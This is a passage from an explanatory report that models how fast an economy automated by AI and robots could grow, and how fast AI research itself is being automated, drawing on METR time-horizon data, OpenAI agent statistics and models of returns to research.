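The cost of replacing workers is less certain. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a later summary of the research, that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the revised tables, a tenfold rise in robot prices and computing needs cuts the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The computing assumption comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match a human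 brain. The estimate's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst plausible case. Binder accepts that needing a thousand times as much computing could slow growth a lot, but expects the cost to keep falling.

### Two shorter calculations

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer in an essay for Forethought without using input-output tables. Their first method compares the value of manufacturing capital with the value it produces. American manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so their capital could produce its own value in about two years. (The essay prints billions instead of trillions and inverts the ratio, but its conclusion is consistent with the correct figures.) Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and estimate a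 year or less.

Their second method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. However, that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, each new factory has only about a year to pay for itself, which raises the factory cost per robot roughly tenfold. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour in robot manufacturing brings it back to about a year.

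Both methods treat the payback time as the doubling time. But with continuous reinvestment, a one-year payback gives a growth rate of 1.0 per year and a doubling time of about eight months, before allowing for wear.

The agreement with Binder is less reassuring than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second. Both calculations also use today's prices. They are useful mainly for checking that the larger model's answer does not come from an error somewhere in hundreds of industry accounts.

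### The first doubling is the slowest

An economy that could double every year would not start doing so as soon as AI could replace its workers, because it would first have to change what it produces. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now but would make up about 17% in the fastest-growing economy, while most of today's consumer services would contribute nothing to growth. In the second essay, Binder calculates the fastest way to make this change without reducing anyone's consumption, using energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy.

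| Doubling of energy output | Current hours | Growth rate (per year) | Around the clock | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 years | 0.16 | 2.4 years | 0.29 |
| Second | 1.9 years | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 0.50 |
| Third | 1.5 years | 0.46 | 1.1 years | 0.63 |
| Long run | 1.3 years | 0.53 | 1.0 years | 0.71 |

These figures leave out construction delays. With plausible delays, the first doubling takes about four years even when factories run around the clock. (The long-run rates are slightly lower than in the first essay because the model groups the economy into 71 industries.)

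Energy grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Its growth rate during the first doubling is less than half the sustained rate. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and everyone needs more of them at once. If machinery doubled in six months, its growth rate would be 1.39 per year, two to three times what the economy could sustain. An industry's early growth can therefore be too low to serve as a ceiling on the sustained rate or too high to serve as a forecast of it.

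Even a very fast-growing sector can add little to total growth while it is small. If an automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and grows at 0.6 per year while everything else stays flat, it initially raises total growth by only about 0.6 percentage points. It needs nearly eight years to become as large as the rest of the economy. Investing more in it at the start speeds up growth, but far less than proportionally. In a simplified version of Binder's model, total output first doubles in about twelve years if investors put 0.1% of GDP into the automated sector each year, and in about five years if they put in 13%.

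### What construction delays do to fast growth

Delays cost more when growth is faster, because the economy gives up more growth while it waits. Suppose a stock of capital K can produce a times its own value in new capital each year, but the new capital starts work only after L years. Then

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If K grows steadily at rate g, the capital that produced today's arrivals was smaller than today's stock by a factor of exp(−gL). Dividing both sides by K gives

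g = a × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it numerically.

| a (per year) | No delay | 0.1-year delay | Half-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.67 | 2.65 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 17.5 | 5.72 | 1.96 |

With a half-year delay, capital that is ten times as productive grows less than four times as fast. Improving the machines raises growth more when growth is slow, but building them sooner helps more once growth is fast. When the productivity of capital, a, is 1 and the delay is half a year, doubling a raises growth by 61%, while halving the delay raises it by 16%. When a is 10, doubling it raises growth by 32% and halving the delay raises it by 45%.

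The relevant delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the average dollar for a factory like that is spent about twelve weeks before completion. Most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. That is plausible for an ordinary factory but harder for a chip plant, where the equipment needs long adjustment after installation.

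Delays also weaken Davidson and Hadshar's argument that growth would speed up as robots became cheaper. If a robot takes half as many resources to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so without delays the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the whole economy, one to ten for chemicals, and 0.2 for computer chips. They expect one to five for robots.

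Suppose costs halve after every three doublings, and a starts at 1. The first nine doublings take about 3.6 years without delays and about 6.0 years with a fixed half-year delay. After those nine doublings, robots cost an eighth as much to make, but with the delay, growth has risen only from 0.70 to 2.40 per year. The delay doesn't refute the argument for acceleration, but it would make the later stages much slower unless construction times fell along with costs.

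### Production methods suited to cheap labour

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and factories had to accommodate people. In the third essay, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if it changed those methods without inventing anything new. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which would double the economy every four to eight months.

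The best-supported change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, assuming fast construction. Robots could also bring ordinary factories closer to the standard of the best ones, and companies could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so there is little reason to build a machine that lasts that long. Companies could also use more labour and less equipment. Together, the four changes give a rate of about 1.3 to 1.4 per year.

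Some old production methods would also help. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but often requires more capital per tonne of steel or aluminium. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, which reflects how fast its capital can reproduce itself, has more than halved since 1947, even though the country became much richer. Actual growth is therefore a poor guide to this kind of ceiling.

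Binder let a model choose between methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that had changed little enough to compare. Combined with the first three changes, this gave a rate of 1.7 to 1.8. That figure deserves less confidence than the first essay's because the AI model Claude estimated without test data how much lighter and less durable each type of equipment could be. The estimates of how easily companies can replace equipment with labour also come from much smaller wage changes.

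Each of these ceilings applies only to the methods assumed in its calculation. Binder thinks existing and past methods cannot raise growth much above 2 per year, so anything faster would need new technology.

### How fast could the power supply double?

New technology has no industry accounts, so the fourth essay uses physics instead. It begins with energy because every industry needs it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that relied on such panels could not sustain a growth rate above 1 per ten days, or 36.5 per year.

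Present solar power is far slower. In an electrified version of Binder's model, solar power takes 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it uses, which alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year. The economy as a whole can grow at 0.48. These figures are close to those in the example with machines and power stations, where the power supply alone allowed 0.67 and the whole economy could sustain only 0.5.

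Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last about 25 years. Binder instead describes a thin plastic film that lasts one year, with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll the film out across the ground and staple it down. Iron-air batteries would supply power at night, and aluminium cables would carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres.

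| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 20 | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories | 16 | 16 days |

Factories matter so much because, when growth is fast, they have little time to make up for the energy used to build them. In a steadily growing economy, the average age of long-lived capital is 1/g, where g is the growth rate. At a growth rate of 20 per year, that is about 18 days, so the energy used to build each factory is spread over far fewer panels than it would be over a normal working life.

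The 16-day figure is a limit only for an economy that uses this particular design, and a better design could beat it. It also doesn't show that the rest of the economy could keep up. When Binder makes energy free in the model of current technology, the economy's maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel become the main constraint. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder finds their limits harder to calculate from physical principles. The fourth essay therefore makes energy seem less likely to prevent doubling in weeks, but it is not a forecast that such doubling will happen.

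The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and covering all its land with these panels would supply about 6,000. Growth of 16 per year would raise power from 18 to 6,000 terawatts in less than five months. Without expanding beyond land, the average growth rate over ten years could be at most ln(6,000/18)/10, or 0.58 per year. That is almost the same as the first essay's 0.59, so here too the room left to grow matters more over a decade than the doubling time.

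### Who would buy it, and who would pay?

People might not want twice as many goods every year. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting anything new that cheap production made possible. But tenfold growth takes only 3.3 doublings, so this reply explains why demand would keep up for a few years of fast growth better than it explains why demand would keep up for decades. Countries in an arms race could keep buying for longer, since each would want more than its rivals had.

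A related objection is that people will consume most of what the economy makes. Americans now consume about four-fifths of output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that reinvestment looks poor today partly because new factories would need workers who don't exist. If robots could staff the factories, investors would have much more reason to build them. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Competition would also push saving up. In an example from *The AI industrial explosion*, two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.80. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second.

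Low saving would slow growth but not return it to normal. In the second essay's model, energy output doubles in under six years even if people consume 80% of GDP, assuming no construction delays. That is a growth rate of at least 0.12 per year. A forecaster who expects 2% growth after full automation therefore needs a reason other than low saving.

### Materials and missing parts

Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times larger, they would have to dig ore that is about 0.15% copper, close to the grade where the energy needed per tonne of copper jumps at least a hundredfold. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful, so Binder estimates that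 metal scarcity would reduce growth by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. If all mining and fuel extraction needed five times as much capital as now, the around-the-clock growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, and at twenty times as much it would fall to 0.17. Switching to electricity would limit the slowdown. With costs projected for 2030, the rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. But four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so a reliable solar economy would need more and would probably grow more slowly until storage became cheaper.

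The most serious technical objection may be that an average can hide a bottleneck. The tables treat machinery from the same industry as interchangeable, but an economy can't replace a missing chip-printing machine with more packaging machines. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. This reply is stronger for an economy already growing steadily than for the transition, when a few specialised suppliers would have to expand many times over. Binder accepts that the model could miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Coarse grouping can also bias the result downward, because it mixes fast-reproducing industries with slow ones. The calculation for the United States gives 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with nearly 400.

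Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This argument works if the last task is quick to learn, like driving a forklift, but is much weaker if the task takes ten years to learn.

### A ceiling is not a forecast

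Many things can keep growth below what production methods allow. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the EA Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That is right about the growth calculation itself, which assumes full automation from the start and so can't show whether or when full automation will happen.

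Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) warned against high confidence in forecasts of explosive growth, partly because they extend economic models beyond the conditions in which the models have worked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called that review, and an earlier report by Davidson, useful thought experiments with limited methods. Using input-output tables addresses part of this criticism, because the tables describe factories that actually exist. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the tables, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. But predicting steel demand five years ahead in a familiar economy is much easier than predicting an economy in which machinery's share of output has risen 16-fold and nobody works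 in the factories.

Binder separately argues that an industrial explosion would be hard to prevent once AI could do the work. If one American state banned robot factories, companies could build them in another, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. Slow adoption might delay it by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Competition is a good reason to expect somebody to start building, but a weaker reason to expect growth close to the ceiling, which would also require very high saving, fast construction and suppliers that all expand on time.

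## How fast AI research is being automated now

Estimates of how fast a robot economy could grow assume full automation, including of the research that improves AI. Developers have not fully automated that research yet, and how fast they seem to be approaching that point depends on the measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them.

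METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

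### How METR estimates a horizon

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. It means that a skilled person would need about 27 hours for the task, which the model may finish much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

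p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

In 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a growth rate of 1.19 per year, or 3.3-fold a year. The recent pace is 2.31 per year, or tenfold a year. A forecaster in March 2025 who took the six-year average as a ceiling would have expected a horizon of at most seven hours by November 2026.

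The most recent part of the record predicted later growth better. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that followed a METR update in January 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate is still tenfold a year. In this case, the short-run peak has so far been close to the sustained rate.

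The exact pace is less certain. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The increase from one hour in March 2025 implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months, while the subsequent increase to 27 hours a year later implies 4.8 months. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it shows how much the estimated doubling time can vary with the choice of models and tasks.

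### Criticisms of the trend

Soon after METR's graph appeared, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that the time a person takes is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine, that the 50% success threshold is arbitrary, and that results on software tasks are weak evidence about other work. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects mainly to the human side of the comparison. He argues that METR timed too few people, that they were unrepresentative, and that the tasks were tidier than most real jobs.

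Errors in the human times matter much more for the horizons than for their growth. If METR's testers took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as high as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check could not rule out that METR used stronger testers on harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

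Marcus and Davis's point about difficulty has some support in the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive. But all the growth since March 2025 has been at horizons of about an hour or more, so the flat region can't explain the recent speed.

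METR also warned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could not measure much longer horizons well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The tasks METR added in November are far longer, which largely fixes this problem for now.

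The November tasks also test work that a computer can't check automatically, and the results partly support the critics. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks too, but there is no comparable doubling time for judgment.

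Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models heavily in those fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. AI research involves both kinds of work, because researchers write a lot of checkable code but also decide which experiments are worth running.

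### A share can't keep doubling

OpenAI's data come from real research work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report under the same main title in November. The second report estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

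The first share doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October, a growth rate of 1.19 per year. It can't double twice more, because that would make it 184%. A logistic curve avoids this by assuming that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by a constant factor over equal periods. Those odds rose 2.85-fold, from 23/77, or 0.30, to 46/54, or 0.85. The same increase over the next seven months would take them to 2.43, a share of 71%.

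| Method | 2–4 hour tasks, May 2027 | 2–4 hour tasks, December 2027 | 4–8 hour tasks, May 2027 | 4–8 hour tasks, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 92% | 184% | 94% | 254% |
| Straight line | 69% | 92% | 57% | 79% |
| Logistic curve | 71% | 87% | 66% | 87% |

The straight line and the logistic curve give nearly the same success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in May, while constant doubling gives a rate more than 20 percentage points higher. But the straight line also passes 100% eventually, and the logistic curve assumes that agents will one day complete almost every task. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible as written, a logistic curve with an 80% ceiling would give 66% in May. Two data points are too few to determine which curve is right.

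The shares depend on what researchers ask for as well as on what agents can do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If monitoring made up 30% of requests and writing this code made up the other 70%, agents would succeed on 41% overall. Reversing the split would raise the success rate to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI warns that such changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the figures.

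The 46% also covers only tasks of one length that somebody chose to give an agent, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. High-level planning was a very small part of what agents wrote up to August, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Why the workplace and the benchmark disagree

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's data contradict METR's trend. Naam compares models' horizons, meaning the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. The horizons Naam estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. A second comparison, using the leading models of September 2026, puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes.

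The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and if β is 1, the matching horizon for 80% success is about seven hours. That is still about 34 times the horizon inside OpenAI.

We can use OpenAI's two task bands to check roughly whether workplace horizons are also growing more slowly. We treat all tasks in a band as having the same length, near the middle of the band (2.8 hours for one and 5.7 for the other), and fit METR's curve through the two points.

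| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend at 50% success but hardly grew at 80%, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon has lagged well behind the forecasts. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data. Even so, the results support Marcus and Davis's complaint about the success threshold, since the same successes and failures give a doubling time of 5 months at 50% and 19 months at 80%.

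The two rates differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. One possible reason is that some requests fail regardless of length, because the instructions are vague or the task is impossible. If a fifth of requests were like that, no improvement in the model could raise overall success above 80%. Naam notes that impossible tasks could be an objection to the comparison. But vague instructions are normal in research, and an agent that can't deal with them still needs human help.

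### More output or faster research?

OpenAI's use of research agents has grown much faster than agents' success rates. Before June 2026, its research agents together worked fewer hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, though some of the rise may come from switching to more expensive models.

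These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends three days on a failed approach adds three days to the total. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. Counts of experiments have a similar weakness, because a simple count treats an experiment on an older model as equal to one on the newest. In the week after 7 August, new security restrictions cut the chips that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of model, by 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, and the number of experiments per active experimenter still reached a record that month.

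OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If that reflects real productivity, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

A randomised trial can avoid that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone did the same task, so changes in delegation can't explain the difference. But the pilot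 tested only one task, with an easily measured goal, and it compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

The pilot also counted only active human time. If a project needs eight hours of active work and 16 hours of waiting for training runs, cutting the active work to 4.4 hours makes the whole project only 1.18 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speed of research itself. METR saw internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to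 AI doing research. If both estimates are right, progress without that help would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

Part of the case rests on an index that combines scores on many tests, where "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a one-time jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well.

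The difference matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Over the next two years, a doubled pace would bring four years of progress at the old rate, a pace of 1.63 times would bring about 3.3 years, and a jump with no change in pace would bring two. Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

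### Algorithmic efficiency

Faster research should eventually show up in algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The eight-month estimate implies a continuous growth rate of 1.04 per year, sustained for 11 years.

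Later work suggests that a few large advances account for much of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain to the move from older neural networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with computing power, so small models improved much less than large ones. A developer can adopt transformers only once, so researchers would have to find another design with a similar advantage to repeat a gain of that size.

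These estimates stop in 2023, before agents did much research, so they can't show whether AI has made algorithms improve faster, but they do provide a baseline for testing that. If AI had doubled the pace of efficiency research, the halving time would have fallen from about eight months to four. Efficiency would then improve eightfold in a year instead of the usual 2.8-fold, a difference large enough to notice even in fairly noisy data.

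### Which of these rates could last?

| Measure | Window | Growth rate (per year) | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 20 months | 2.0 to 2.3 | Depends on the tasks and the success threshold |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours done unaided | 7 months | 1.19 | Can't exceed 100%, and the mix of tasks may have changed |
| Agent working time per human workday at OpenAI | About 2.5 months | At least 5.4 | Started from a low level and counts failed work |
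| Value of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher | 1 month | 5.8 | One month, valued at list prices |
| Computing needed to train to a given level (inverse) | 11 years | 1.04 | Ends in 2023 and depends heavily on one new design |

The fastest rates come from the shortest windows, as usual, and are also the ones most clearly driven by spending. If the median researcher's use of agents kept growing 62% a month, it would be worth about $780,000 a day by October 2027. Use can still rise a lot as agents get cheaper, but the same amount of work would then be worth less at list prices.

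Random noise matters less for METR's trend, because the trend covers many models and tasks and has lasted much longer than any one lucky result. METR follows the best models at each date, which favours models with lucky scores, but this happens at both ends of the trend, so the effect on measured growth should be small. The choice of measure is a bigger concern, because developers and commentators can pick from dozens of statistics about AI research, and the fastest-rising ones tend to get the most attention.

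Some of the growth in horizons may also come from a temporary source. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to the expansion of reinforcement learning. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 5% to 50% of its training computing, reinforcement learning computing grows tenfold even if the total stays flat, but its share can then double only once. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing, much as AI chip production could outpace wafer production only until AI chips used all the wafers.

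Developers have probably also automated the easiest research tasks first. Agents do well at monitoring training runs, where problems are fairly easy to recognise, but do much worse at designing evaluations that researchers find useful. If the remaining tasks are harder, the same improvement in models will automate less new work. The steady trend in METR's time horizons doesn't rule this out, because a horizon can double while agents remain poor at particular parts of a researcher's job.

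Other sources of growth can repeat. Chip companies keep adding computing power, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and developers can build new training tasks for skills that models lack. AI's help with research can also grow as the models improve. If METR is right that this help already accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the recent pace depends less on one-off gains than the figures on spending and agent use suggest.

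## Feedback, bottlenecks and forecasts of automated AI research

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Whether past peak growth rates limit future growth depends largely on whether this feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which chipmakers also faced.

Economists compare the two with a simple model. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let E be research effort. Then

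dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

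g = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, growth gets 7% faster with each doubling. If λ is 0.35 and β is still 0.5, it gets 10% slower.

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes that long.

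| λ (with β = 0.5) | Doublings in five years | Average growth rate (per year) | Doubling time after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 8.7 | 1.20 | 10.5 months |
| 0.50 | 13.3 | 1.85 | 4.5 months |
| 0.60 | 32.2 | 4.47 | 2 weeks |

When λ is 0.35, the peak growth rate comes first and is a valid upper bound on the sustained rate, and the five-year average is about 65% of the growth rate during the first doubling. When λ is 0.6, the peak always comes last, and the five-year average is 2.4 times the rate during the first doubling.

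After one year, software would have improved 5.5-fold with the lower λ and 7.2-fold with the higher one. Measurement error could easily hide this difference, since published estimates of recent software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year.

Even when growth slows with each doubling, growth after automation may exceed its earlier peak, because automation also suddenly increases research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of one researcher's work takes about 500,000. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

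If effective research effort rose only 30-fold and λ were 0.35, progress would immediately become 3.3 times as fast. It would then slow with every doubling, but would take more than two years to fall back to its old pace.

When λ exceeds β, the model produces infinite software in a finite time, about five and a half years in the example. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop approaches zero. By year five of the example, software is doubling every two weeks. If training a leading AI model still takes three months, each new one would have to be about 64 times as good as the last. Ord also describes growth that speeds up forever without reaching infinity, as when the growth rate rises by a fixed amount, instead of a fixed percentage, with each doubling.

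Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That is about 40 doublings, so the continuous growth rate could average at most about 2.8 per year over ten years, however high it was at its peak.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

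*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) examined three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. From these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months.

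A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because, as Ord notes, the standard version of this model assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. A value above 1 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. One possible explanation, from Chan and colleagues, is that computing power grew quickly over the same period and some of its effect may have been credited to research.

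The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so the value of λ matters even if r is right. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, progress would take about 37 months to become ten times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a shorter method. If software has been improving at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of all research inputs. They take both to be threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. But they cite another estimate that software improves tenfold a year when post-training and other methods count too, which would raise r to 2.1. It is therefore unclear from the available data whether growth would slow down or speed up.

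### When better chips join the loop

Research can also improve chips, which lets a developer run more AI researchers. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model how progress in each field can raise research output in the others. They put these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

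A version with just two fields shows why the connections matter. Let r₁ be the return to software research, r₂ the return to chip research, and f the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

f × (r₁ + r₂) > 1

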